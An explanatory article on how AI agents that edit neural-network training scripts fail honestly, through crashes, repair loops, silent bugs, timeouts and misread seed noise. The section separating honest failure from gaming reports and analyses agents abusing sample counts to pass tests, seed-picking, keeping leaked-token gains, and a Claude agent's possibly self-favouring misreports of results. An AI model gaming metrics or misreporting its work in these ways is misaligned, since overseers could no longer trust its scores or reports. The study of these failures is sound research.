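# Honest failures of AI agents that edit training scripts: crashes, silent bugs, early stopping, lost records and misread noise

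## What does an agent that edits a training script do, and what counts as an honest failure?

A training script is the program that defines a neural network and trains it on data. Machine-learning researchers improve these scripts largely by trial and error. They change something, retrain the network and check whether the result improved. Language-model agents now do this work unattended for hours or days. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to edit files and run commands, reads the output and chooses its next step. Its operators supply the tools, memory files, prompts and stopping rules, which together are called the harness.

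Agents sometimes game this task by raising their score in a way that the people who set it would reject. In an honest failure, the agent pursues the intended goal but makes a mistake, such as dropping a good idea after a crash or mistaking a lucky run for progress. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the agent works on and what it reads after each attempt.

### Inside a training script

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, is a convenient example because nearly everything an agent may change is in one file, `train.py`. The file has about 630 lines and trains a small GPT, the type of network behind chatbots.

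The file defines a model, a stack of layers that takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. After each batch of text, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers its behaviour depends on, to make the right tokens more probable. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments, and a schedule varies that rate over the run. By default, according to the code guide *Autoresearch*, the rate stays constant for the first half of training and then falls linearly to zero, so the loss at the midpoint is a poor guide to the loss at the end. A separate file contains the data-loading code, which packs documents into rows of 2,048 tokens and feeds them to the model.

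A typical edit is small. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), which examines what agents change in this file, shows several that the loop accepted. At iteration 14, an agent raised an averaging constant in the AdamW optimizer from 0.95 to 0.97. At iteration 27, it replaced one kind of normalization layer with another. Normalization layers keep the numbers passing between layers in a steady range.

The score is the validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text outside its training data. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28 on the right token, or about 1 in 27. Karpathy's evaluation code converts the loss into bits per byte (`val_bpb`) by dividing the total error by ln 2 times the number of bytes of text. If tokens average four bytes,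 a loss of 2.77 per token comes to 2.77 / (0.693 × 4), or 1.0 bit per byte. Lower is better on both scales, but bits per byte also makes models with different vocabularies comparable.

Training starts from random weights, and many scripts also randomize the order of the data. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the seed, which `train.py` sets to 42. Changing only the seed changes the final loss slightly. This variation, called seed noise, matters because the improvements that agents look for are also small. In one overnight session, several separate edits together lowered `val_bpb` from 0.9979 to 0.9697, an improvement of 0.028.

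Memory and time limit each run. The graphics processor (GPU) has to hold the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the intermediate results for every row in the batch. If an edit pushes the total past the card's capacity, the program crashes with an out-of-memory error. The default script processes 128 rows, or 262,144 tokens, at once and does so twice before each update of the weights. Doubling this to 256 rows removes the second pass but roughly doubles the memory needed for intermediate results. Training stops after five minutes whatever the agent has changed. An edit that makes each step take 20 percent longer therefore reduces the number of steps by 17 percent, so it helps only if the remaining steps improve the model enough to make up for the lost ones.

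### One turn of the loop

Karpathy's design uses three files. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation, the time budget and the evaluation, and the agent may not edit it. The agent may change anything in `train.py`. `program.md` contains the human's instructions in plain English. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* describes the procedure, based on the repository as of 28 March 2026.

The agent first runs the script unaltered to get a baseline. Then it edits `train.py` to try one idea and commits the change, which saves a snapshot in the version-control tool git. It starts the training run and sends the printed output to a file, because the text from hundreds of runs would otherwise fill its working memory. When the run ends, it reads the score, `val_bpb`, and peak memory use from that file. It adds a line to a table of results with the snapshot, the two figures, a status and a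 short description. If the score is better than that of the best version so far, the agent keeps the snapshot and builds the next edit on it. Otherwise it restores the best version. Git does not track the table, so the record of a discarded attempt stays there after its code is removed from the script.

Suppose the baseline scores 0.9979. The agent raises a learning rate, gets 0.9932 and keeps the edit. It then tries a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer), gets 1.0050 and undoes the edit. Under its instructions, the agent should also favor simplicity, rejecting a tiny gain that needs a lot of new code and keeping an edit that gets an equal score with less code.

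When a run crashes, the agent should fix an easy mistake and rerun, but if the idea itself is broken it should log a crash and move on. The script aborts if the loss exceeds 100 or is no longer a number, and a run that lasts more than ten minutes counts as a failure. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test task, gives its agents much the same rule, treating a crash, a memory overrun or a missing final loss as a failed experiment unless an obvious bug has a quick fix.

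It is important to distinguish a coding mistake from a bad idea. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The cause was one large matrix that the code built unnecessarily. After the matrix was replaced, the method clearly beat the baseline.

Then the loop starts again, about twelve times an hour or a hundred times a night. The agent's instructions, which the software vendor Verdent quotes in its guide, say not to pause and ask a human whether to continue. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* for Fortune, reported a two-day session in which the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. About 97 percent of its attempts yielded nothing worth keeping, which is ordinary in research. An experiment that shows an idea does not help is a success for the agent if the experiment really tested the idea and the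 agent read the result correctly.

### The speedrun task

Much of the evidence on how agents fail comes from a related task, the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started. Contestants train a GPT with 124 million parameters (weights) to a validation loss of 3.28. In the original version, the fastest training time wins. Contributors cut that time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half by March 2026.

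The optimizer track ranks entries by training steps instead of minutes, and the entry with the fewest steps wins. An elaborate optimizer is therefore not penalized if it takes longer per step. The model, the data and the architecture are fixed. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initialization (how the script draws its starting weights) and some hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate.

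Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran two coding agents on this track for two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and described the work in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The reference optimizer needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225, according to its run archive, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. The agents worked from text files containing the rules, the mission, a current plan and a running log that let a new session resume the work after the old one's memory filled up. They made about 10,000 runs and got down to 2,930 steps.

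In August 2026 the company repeated the exercise with 18 models and no internet access, and published the results as *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The agent makes a different comparison from the one in Karpathy's loop. It picks a number of steps in advance, trains for that long and checks whether the loss still gets under the target. It screens recipes with single runs to save compute. To claim a record, it has to train the same recipe eight times, on seeds it cannot alter, and the mean loss has to be below 3.27859. Because this threshold is slightly below the target of 3.28, a recipe that only just misses the target would pass by luck about one time in a thousand.

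### Where honest failure ends and gaming begins

Some of these rules are not technically enforced. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a short reading of the code, points out that an agent could delete the time limit in `train.py`, which only the instructions forbid. An agent needs freedom to do real research, but that freedom also lets it cheat. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares Claude Code and Codex in a similar loop, asks whether an agent that makes hundreds of decisions unsupervised optimizes the intended objective or the literal one.

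An honest failure differs from gaming in what the agent was trying to do, given what it had reason to believe. The edited code rarely shows this. The agent's notes, its reasoning and the order of its actions are better evidence, and the best evidence is what it does when it learns of the problem. An agent that made an honest mistake withdraws the false gain. If it keeps the gain after learning that it is false, it is gaming from that point on, even if the original mistake was honest.

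In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's progress chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The rules allowed the edit, the score went down, and the loop kept it. But changing the seed reveals nothing about how to train networks, and its benefit should not carry over to the next version of the script. The same edit would be a misreading of noise if the agent took it for a real improvement, but gaming the metric if the agent knew that seeds shift the loss by chance and went looking for a favourable one.

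A recipe can also pass by luck when nobody has manipulated the seed. If an agent submits a hundred recipes that each just miss the target, and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^100, or about one in ten. An agent misled by such a pass has done nothing dishonest, but it would be dishonest to rerun one unchanged recipe until a batch of runs passed and then report only that batch. Prime Intellect fixed the seeds and the number of runs partly because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

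An accidental leak of future tokens is a harder case, because the false gain can be huge. A language model must predict each token from the ones before it. During training, the network processes a whole row of tokens at once, and a mask blocks each position from the tokens that follow. An edit that drops the mask, or averages some quantity over the entire row, gives the model information about the tokens it must predict, and the loss falls sharply. The speedrun rules in *modded nanogpt* require "a valid probability model of language", which a leaking model is not. Karpathy's protected evaluation might not catch the leak, since it runs whatever model the agent has edited. The optimizer track's fixed architecture rules out this kind of leak.

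An agent that introduces such a leak by accident has written a bug. When five minutes of training improves the score more than a night's accumulated gains, the agent has a strong reason to check for a leak. Failing to check is careless but still honest, whereas keeping the score after finding the leak is gaming.

Over-optimistic reports are harder to classify, since no score depends on them. While writing up its first experiment, Prime Intellect asked Claude about the two agents' work, and Claude wrongly replied that in one phase Codex had never repeated its runs on several seeds. This looks like a search mistake, because Claude had missed files whose names ended in "_seed1234" where it expected "_s1", and it admitted the error when challenged. A second case is less clearly an honest mistake. A Claude agent that monitored progress listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had a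 run at 2,949. It explained that Codex had not committed the run, but elsewhere in the same answer it reported other uncommitted runs.

Innocent mistakes should sometimes favour the agent and sometimes count against it. Prime Intellect had the impression that Claude's mistakes tended to favour Claude, though it calls this part of its account "mostly vibe", and a handful of examples cannot establish a bias. Even an established bias would not prove intent, because people overrate their own work without meaning to. A report is dishonest when the agent knows of contrary evidence and leaves it out in order to mislead. Otherwise, a mistaken report is a failure to keep track of the record.

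### What each failure leaves behind

Intentions are hard to establish, so it helps to sort honest failures by the evidence they leave. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes a system of several agents running experiments together, partly does this. It separates runtime errors, which the agents can usually repair themselves, from evaluation bugs that silently corrupt results. It also describes an agent that settled on one type of model too early and never tried a stronger one.

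A crash leaves an error message, and the agent fails if it then keeps trying the same useless repair or abandons a sound idea. With a silent bug, the run finishes and prints a plausible loss although the intended change is missing or wrong, and an agent that reads only two figures from the output is unlikely to notice. An agent that stops early leaves part of its budget unused, for instance by waiting hours for a reply it was told not to ask for. Poor tracking leaves contradictions in the log, such as a summary that doesn't match the runs it describes. When an agent mistakes noise for an improvement, the gain disappears on a rerun.

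Some of these traces take more work to read than others. An error message takes none, and a clock is enough to reveal idle time. To find a contradiction, someone has to reread the log. To find a silent bug, someone has to compare what the code does with what the agent meant it to do. Exposing a lucky result takes new training runs, eight for each record claim in the speedrun. One trace can also hide another. Prime Intellect saw weaker models treat their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Once that conclusion is in the log, the agent disregards the error message and avoids an idea it never tested.

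## Why do agents get stuck repairing crashes?

Agents sometimes spend nearly a whole session on a single error, even though crashes are easy to notice and often easy to fix. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 72 of an agent's 74 scripts failed because they passed the same outdated argument to the same library. Whether an agent stops repeating an error depends partly on the kind of error and partly on what its harness shows it of earlier attempts.

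### How training scripts crash

A shape error occurs when two blocks of numbers that should fit together don't. The attention layer of a GPT, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, splits each token's vector into equal slices called heads. With a width of 768 and 12 heads, each head gets 64 numbers. If an agent tries 10 heads, code that rounds 76.8 down to 76 uses only 760 of the 768 numbers. The program crashes when it tries to rearrange 768 numbers into ten rows of 76.

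The agent can patch that line by making the layer produce 760 numbers. Then the layer's output matrix fails, because it takes 768 inputs. If the agent changes this matrix to 760 by 760, the next step crashes, because it adds the layer's 760-wide output to its 768-wide input. Widening the whole model to 770 gives each head exactly 77 numbers, but many scripts encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers within each head, which fails because 77 is odd. A cleaner repair is to choose the width and the number of heads together, for example 10 heads at a width of 640, although narrowing the model also changes the experiment.

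Memory errors can be predicted with arithmetic. At every position in the text, the network outputs one score for each entry in its vocabulary. A batch of 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens has 65,536 positions, so a vocabulary of 50,304 entries requires about 3.3 billion scores. Stored as 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, they take up 13.2 GB. Training also needs a gradient for every score, which takes another 13.2 GB in the same format. If the agent doubles the batch, these two arrays alone need about 53 GB of an 80 GB card.

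An out-of-memory error shows the allocation that failed, which is just the one requested when the GPU's memory was nearly full. So an agent may enlarge a layer in the middle of the network and get the crash when the output scores are computed. One sound repair is to split the batch of 64 sequences into two groups of 32, process them one after the other, and add up the gradients before updating the weights. This halves the memory for the scores and leaves the update essentially the same. Halving the batch also stops the crash, but it changes what the experiment tests.

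A version error occurs when an agent writes code for a different release of a library than the one installed. The 72 failures above were of this kind. LightGBM, a library for decision-tree models, used to accept the argument `early_stopping_rounds` in its training function. Newer releases reject it with a `TypeError` and expect a callback, a function that the user passes in separately. Language models were trained on years of code in the old style, and they still produce it.

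A run can time out even when nothing in the code is wrong. The harness kills any run that exceeds its time limit, and the agent may get no error message except that time ran out.

### How one crash becomes a loop

Agents often get stuck when an error message points to the line that failed and the cause is far from that line. *MLReplicate* (2026) examines logs from Tiny Scientist, a system in which one language-model stage plans an experiment and later stages write and run it. One recurring message, `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'shape'`, means that a line tried to read the dimensions of something that did not exist. The mistake was in the plan. In other crashes, the code was written to read audio spectrograms, but the benchmark was made of text. An agent can rewrite the failing line many times without getting closer to a working experiment, because no change to that line will supply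 the missing audio.

Sometimes an agent finds the line that causes a crash but fails to change it. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen 3.6+ used `torch.compile`, a PyTorch feature that translates a network into faster code. The translated code crashed in every script the agent launched. The agent repeatedly tried to delete the line, but the text it asked the editing tool to replace didn't match the file's whitespace, so each edit failed. The run ended without a saved model.

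An agent that cannot remember its earlier repairs is likely to try them again. *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (2026) gives an example from outside machine learning. To save space, its system erased the repair agent's edits and tool calls after each failed cycle and had the agent write a summary of what it had tried. The summaries mostly failed to stop the agent from looping, and its guesses filled the file with garbage.

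Keeping every failed attempt in view has its own cost, at least for small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how the record of a failure changes the chance of repeating it. Let *a* be an action that fails, *C* the text the model had before trying it, and *o* the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

G = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*).

An error message should make the failed action less probable, which would make G positive, but G was negative for all six models. The odds of each token in the failed action rose by a factor of about 2.8. When the models chose among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

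To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83 percent of the effect remained. The models were mainly copying text already in their context. Telling them not to repeat the action did not help, and deleting the failed attempt was the worst option because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the failed action with a short description of what had gone wrong worked.

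These models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger ones copied less, so the numbers are a poor guide to frontier agents. The point about deletion applies to models of any size, because a model that always picks its most probable output will give the same answer to the same text.

An episode in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) fits this. An agent rewrote `train.py` for fifteen actions without one successful run. Then the harness replaced its context, and the agent had to reread its files from disk. It found a mistake in how the script set aside validation data, and the script ran at action 21. Rereading the code without the history of its earlier attempts may have helped the agent find the mistake, but one episode cannot show that.

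Loops of this kind are also common in failed runs on ordinary software tasks. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found repeated backtracking in 28.2 percent of failed runs and loss of context in 27.6 percent. Only 8 percent of edits were followed directly by a terminal command, the step that would show whether the edit worked.

### A shared registry of bugs

The loops described so far involve one agent working through one line of attempts. Many research agents explore several lines at once, and the same bug can then come up independently in each.

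AIDE and ML-Master, the two systems that Au and colleagues mainly studied, both search for a good script by growing a tree in which each node is a complete script. At every step, the language model drafts a new script, repairs one that crashed or improves one that works. AIDE chooses each step by a fixed greedy rule. ML-Master runs several workers in parallel and chooses a branch by weighing both its past success and how rarely the workers have tried it.

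In both systems, the model uses the actual error only when it writes a script to repair the crash, and starts other branches without it. This is wasteful because much of what the model could learn from an error applies to the whole tree. For example, if the machine has a recent version of LightGBM, the old argument will fail in every branch.

Au and colleagues added what they call a debug consultant, which works as follows:

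1. When a script crashes, the system compresses the long error output into a short record with the type of error, a brief signature and the approach that caused it.
2. It adds the record to a registry for the whole tree, together with any repairs that failed. When some branch finds a repair that works, the registry gets that as well. One entry bans `verbose_eval` in LightGBM's training function and gives the callback to use instead.
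3. Before the model drafts or improves a script, the system puts the list of banned patterns and working alternatives into its prompt. Before a repair, it looks up the records that match the current error and marks the failed repairs as things never to do.
4. Separately from the registry, fixed rules end any branch that times out or produces an empty log.

They tested this with GPT-5-mini on nine tasks with tabular data, meaning rows and columns as in a spreadsheet. Each system had ten runs per task with different seeds, and each run had two hours on 22 processor cores. These are the results for AIDE:

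| Measure | Without the consultant | With the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that met a bug already seen in the same run | 46.0% | 7.8% |
| Scripts that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Series of crashes that ended at the first repair | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average number of attempts per series | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Runs good enough for a gold medal | 22 of 90 | 38 of 90 |

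A gold medal here means a score in the top 10 percent of the human leaderboard. With the consultant, ML-Master went from 18 gold medals to 29. All 90 of its runs had already produced valid submissions without the consultant, so the improvement didn't come from fixing failed runs.

The extra working scripts led to a better model on the task where the agent had 72 failures. Without the consultant, the agent ended up with a single LightGBM model and a code comment saying that early stopping was unavailable "due to environment limitations". That model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the consultant and the same language model and seed, 31 of 39 scripts worked, and the agent had time to combine three models and adjust their predictions. The combined model scored 0.952.

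Across all tasks, the link between the number of working scripts in a run and its final score is weaker, with a correlation of r = 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The share of working scripts also fell on two tasks where it had already been high, from 86.2 to 72.5 percent on one and from 89.8 to 87.3 percent on the other. Much of the overall gain came from three tasks on which fewer than one script in seven had worked before.

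With the consultant, 69 percent of runs produced a working script at the first step, against 3 percent without it. A registry that starts out empty can't easily explain this gap, because the first script in a tree has no earlier crashes to learn from. Au and colleagues write that the consultant supplies the constraints of the environment before the agent writes any code, which suggests that some knowledge was there from the start. If so, the drop from 46 to 7.8 percent reflects more than the sharing of errors within a run. The drop also includes any effect of the timeout rules, which were introduced in the same package.

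The contents of the shared record matter. ML-Master already had a memory that carried results between branches, but it marked crashed scripts only as buggy, without recording the cause. When Au and colleagues encouraged it to tune its settings more thoroughly, it ran into an incompatibility between two libraries and produced up to 12 identical failures in a row. The model responded to each crash by trying another version of the same approach. The registry lists banned patterns along with something to write instead, where an alternative is known. Gumaan's results suggest that such a list could cause trouble by putting the forbidden text back in front of the model, but the alternatives may reduce that risk, and GPT-5-mini is far more capable than the models Gumaan tested.

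Another remedy is to make the agent leave a failing branch. Au and colleagues had AIDE go back to the point where a repeated error first appeared and choose among the neighbouring branches by Thompson sampling, a method that favours branches with a good record but still tries those with a short one. They also raised the number of initial drafts from 5 to 20. When both versions had 20 drafts, the sampling cut the number of runs without any result from 33 to 15 out of 90. Ordinary AIDE with 5 drafts had 17 such runs, so most of the improvement made up for harm that came with the extra drafts.

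### What tabular tasks cannot show

The registry works best for facts that hold in every branch, such as version errors. The errors typical of neural networks depend on other settings in the script. Ten heads fail at a width of 768 but work at 640, so a registry that banned ten heads would rule out good designs. Memory use also depends on combinations of settings. The output scores for 64 sequences take 13.2 GB when each sequence has 1,024 tokens, but about 105 GB when each has 8,192, which is more than an 80 GB card holds. A useful entry would have to record the conditions under which a setting failed, and Au and colleagues' tasks did not test whether a registry can do this.

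The 46 percent figure is also a share of scripts, not of time. A script that crashes on tabular data usually does so within moments, while a working one has to train its models. In neural-network training, a crash can come after hours, so repeated bugs could be rarer there and still waste more of the budget.

Another limit is that Au and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini, because the study took more than a thousand two-hour runs and a frontier model would have cost about ten times as much per token. A stronger model might write the correct call the first time, or need to see the error only once, so the registry would help less. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) found that its untuned baseline models mostly failed by repeating useless edits, while frontier models avoided this. But no model can have learned the quirks of a cluster it has never used, or of a library released after its training.

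*AlphaLab*, whose agents train networks on GPUs, has a remedy much like the registry. When the share of failed jobs passes a threshold, a supervising agent reads the recent logs, looks for a common cause and writes a rule into a file that all the workers read. The workers also start with general advice, such as to begin with a batch size of 64 to avoid running out of memory, and to wrap the main program in code that catches errors and saves partial results. But catching errors can also hide them, as the agent's own code did with the `TypeError` in Au and colleagues' run with 72 failures.

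### Crashes in neural-network training

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, June 2025) is the earliest large study of agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, and it's best read as a record of how agents performed then. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent got the script of one speedrun record and had to reproduce the speedup of the next. Agents got either no hint or a description of the change, ranging from pseudocode to a short paper. The models were DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each search produced 20 scripts, with an hour to run each one and at most five repairs in a row.

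Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scripts crashed most often, and the share that failed grew as the search went on, until failed scripts outnumbered working ones. DeepSeek-R1 produced more broken scripts when the search included repair steps, which suggests that it was bad at fixing its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scripts crashed least often but recovered little of the human speedup. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its code crashed less because it did not properly implement the faster methods.

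Trying to repair crashes brought no clear benefit with these models. Searches that dropped broken scripts and went back to working ones did about as well as searches that tried to fix them.

Some of the tasks also required software that the models had probably never seen. Records 12 to 14 use FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing custom attention layers that came out in August 2024. The conference slides for *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) describe it as outside the models' knowledge. Documentation doesn't help much if a model cannot fit the new tool into a complicated script. When Zhao and colleagues supplied documentation and usage examples for record 12, the share of the human speedup that the models recovered fell from 10 to 6 percent for o3-mini and from 9 to 7 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

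By April 2026, failed runs were rare on smaller training tasks. Kampa and colleagues ran seven agents five times on each of seven tasks, with one GPU and 40 to 120 minutes per run. Only 6 of the 245 runs ended without a valid score. In three of these, training had gone well, but `torch.compile` had added a prefix to the name of every saved weight, so the grading program could not load the model. In a fourth, the agent refused to do the task. The other two were crashes in Qwen 3.6+'s code, including the one with the failed edits.

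Memory errors return when agents train larger models. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten frontier models up to six days on a shared cluster to turn a 30-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. Six percent of their 5,391 GPU jobs failed, but that rate understates the trouble because many of the problems came at the start, when nothing else could proceed. The three agents that planned from the start to train all the weights spent their first hours on memory errors.

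A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs about 480 GB, not counting intermediate results, so the program has to divide it among several GPUs. When the program runs out of memory, the cause may be how the model is divided, the batch or a library's default settings, and the error message looks much the same in each case.

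GLM-5.3 ran 39 test jobs over seven hours with a standard training library, then dropped the library and wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times faster. Kimi K3 measured the speed of data transfer between the GPUs, used the result to work out how they were connected, and moved the optimizer's averages to ordinary memory. Both were slow to get going, but they weren't stuck like the LightGBM agent, since they changed their approach or gathered new information. All ten agents in the study eventually produced a working assistant.

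### Runs that time out

A timeout can waste more time than any other crash, because the run uses all the time it was allowed before it fails. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace of Claude Opus 4.5 training the small language model Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The agent had ten hours on one GPU. It collected 203,178 training examples and started a run that would go through them twice. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, at step 9,646 of 25,398 (38 percent).

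The agent could have predicted this after a few minutes of training. The run took about 2.1 seconds per step, so the full 25,398 steps needed 15 hours, 1.5 times the whole budget.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass. This time the run finished, but the evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing. This error message included the file's name, and the agent correctly reasoned that Gemma needs the file because the model also handles images. It downloaded the file and scored 28.7 percent on the coding benchmark HumanEval. A last run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 percent, up from zero at the start. The agent recovered well, but it had only the time left after the first run to do so.

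An agent can also diagnose an error correctly but too late. In the other Qwen 3.6+ failure that Kampa and colleagues describe, the agent had applied random colour changes to the images in a segmentation task and, by mistake, to the masks that label each pixel. It identified the error and wrote three corrected scripts, but none finished training before time ran out.

How a harness should treat a timeout depends on why the script was too slow. Au and colleagues' rule ends the branch, which makes sense if a slow script will probably stay too slow. But under that rule, Opus 4.5 would have had to abandon an approach that only needed less data. A less strict option is to make sure unfinished runs can still be scored. In the speedrun task of *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), scripts must print a validation loss every 125 steps, and the harness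 kills them after 25 minutes. If a script has printed a usable loss by then, the attempt is valid and gets the score it had reached. A timeout counts as a failure only if there is no usable loss.

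## How can a change run without error and still be wrong?

Training code rarely raises an error if a mistaken calculation can still be carried out. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a programmer who mirrors some training images but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can still work fairly well because it can learn to recognize the mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. Karpathy writes that a misconfigured network raises an error only "if you're lucky", and that most of the time it trains but works a bit worse.

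An agent's edit can fail silently in three ways. It may never take effect, do something other than what the agent intended, or do what the agent intended but also change something else.

### Edits that never take effect

Suppose an agent doubles a learning rate near the top of a script, but a later line loads a settings file that still has the old value:

```python
config = {"lr": 0.02}                      # the agent's edit
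config.update(load_settings("run.yaml"))   # run.yaml has lr: 0.01
```

The script trains at 0.01, and the agent concludes that doubling the rate makes no difference.

New weights can also drop out. An optimizer adjusts only the weights that the script hands to it, and speedrun scripts often select these by their number of dimensions:

```python
matrices = [p for p in model.parameters() if p.ndim >= 2]
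optimizer = Muon(matrices, lr=0.025)
```

Suppose an agent adds a new branch to each layer and multiplies its output by a learnable number, called a gate. The gate starts at zero so that the branch's effect can grow gradually during training. A single number has no dimensions, so the condition excludes the gate from the optimizer. Unless another optimizer updates it, the gate stays at zero for the whole run. The network computes exactly what it did before the edit, but more slowly, and the agent records that the branch doesn't help.

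One warning sign is a loss too close to the baseline. Many agents in Prime Intellect's August experiment found that rerunning the same recipe on the same seed changes the loss much less than changing the seed does, but still changes it, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. If an agent changes the learning rate and the loss moves no more than it does between same-seed reruns, the new rate probably never reached the optimizer. This test is less useful for new layers, because adding one can change the random starting weights of everything created after it.

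### Edits that do the wrong thing

Scaling mistakes are easy to make in optimizer code. Muon, the speedrun's reference optimizer, turns each update of a weight matrix into one whose rows all have a length of about 1. Row normalization adjusts the rows of the update to a common length. An agent could write it in either of these ways:

```python
update / update.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)                # length 1
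update / update.pow(2).mean(dim=1, keepdim=True).sqrt()  # typical entry 1
```

In a matrix with 768 columns, a row whose typical entry is 1 has a length of √768, or about 27.7. The second version therefore takes steps 27.7 times as large as the first, so a learning rate of 0.025 acts like one of 0.69. The run may still finish, but its loss will be poor even if row normalization is a good idea.

Shape mistakes don't always cause crashes either. When two tensors (blocks of numbers) have different shapes, PyTorch stretches them to fit if its rules allow it, which programmers call broadcasting:

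```python
# pred has shape (64, 1), target has shape (64,)
loss = ((pred - target) ** 2).mean()
```

The programmer wants 64 differences, one per example. PyTorch instead produces a 64 by 64 table that compares every prediction with every target, and averages all 4,096 entries. The network minimizes this loss by predicting the average target every time. The loss falls while the network learns that average, so the run looks healthy at first.

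Experienced programmers make such mistakes too. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) reports one in GCViT, an image model in the widely used library timm. The model cuts each image into windows and gives every window a summary of its whole image. With two images, A and B, and two windows each, the windows come in the order A, A, B, B. The code repeated the summaries in the order A, B, A, B, so half the windows got the summary of the wrong image. The model's predictions therefore depended on which other images were in the batch, and this error was not visible in the loss curve.

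### Edits that change something else

An agent's new layer may work as intended but use so much memory that the agent cuts the batch from 64 sequences to 16. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, each step now covers 16,384 tokens instead of 65,536. Over 3,000 steps, the model sees 49 million tokens instead of 197 million. If the loss gets worse, the agent can't tell whether the layer or the missing data is to blame. Accumulating gradients over four small batches, the same repair as for memory errors, would have kept the data constant:

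```python
for part in batch.chunk(4):
    (model(part) / 4).backward()   # model returns the mean loss
optimizer.step()
```

Without the division by 4, the gradient is four times too large, and so is each step of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so its steps barely change and the mistake is hard to notice.

A side effect can also make a bad idea look good. When training stops after five minutes, a smaller batch allows more steps. In an autoresearch session that Vanchhit Khare described for O'Reilly in *I Let an AI Agent Run 40 Experiments While I Slept* (2026), halving the batch size gave the biggest single improvement. If the agent had added a useless layer in the same edit, it could have credited the layer with the gain.

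Replacing the optimizer usually changes the step size. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.001, plain gradient descent moves a weight by 0.00001, while Adam moves it by roughly 0.01. In its May experiment, Prime Intellect noticed that agents trying a new optimizer sometimes didn't retune the learning rate. They started with the settings specific to that optimizer instead, and dropped some promising methods too early.

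### The linter that changed a learning rate

Khare's session also contains a well-documented case of an edit that didn't take effect. The agent wanted to set `SCALAR_LR`, the learning rate for a small group of single-number weights, to 0.5. But a linter, a program that checks code for style and likely errors, was running on the rented machine and changed the value to 0.3 every time the agent saved `train.py`. The runs finished and their scores were plausible. Khare found the problem only when he started reading the logs, after experiments 30 to 38 had brought no improvement.

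He estimates the loss at about four hours of computing, which must be generous, since 40 five-minute experiments take only 3 hours and 20 minutes of training. It's also unclear how much the linter contributed to the plateau, since nobody reran the rejected edits at 0.5. The agent kept 9 of its 40 experiments. At that rate, nine failures in a row would happen by chance about one time in ten, and more often once the easy improvements were gone.

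Still, the linter could have spoiled the comparisons. Suppose that training at 0.3 instead of 0.5 makes the score worse by 0.002, and that the best version so far was trained at 0.5. An edit that would improve the score by 0.001 but is tested at 0.3 then appears to make it worse by 0.001, and the agent discards it.

Khare writes that the agent had no way to detect the change, because it looked at Git's record of edits and not at the file as it ran. But the agent had several ways to find out. If the linter acted before the commit, the commit itself contained 0.3. If it acted afterwards, running `git diff` just before the launch would have shown the altered line. The simplest method is to have the script print the settings that the optimizer actually received:

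```python
for group in optimizer.param_groups:
    print(group["lr"], len(group["params"]))
```

The log would then have shown 0.3 where the agent expected 0.5. These lines would also reveal an override from a settings file, and a missing gate would show up as too few weight tensors. Khare proposes a short check that the file hasn't changed since the agent saved it, which would catch the linter's edit but not the settings file's override. But an autoresearch agent reads only two figures from its output, so the harness itself should compare the planned and actual settings and stop the run if they differ.

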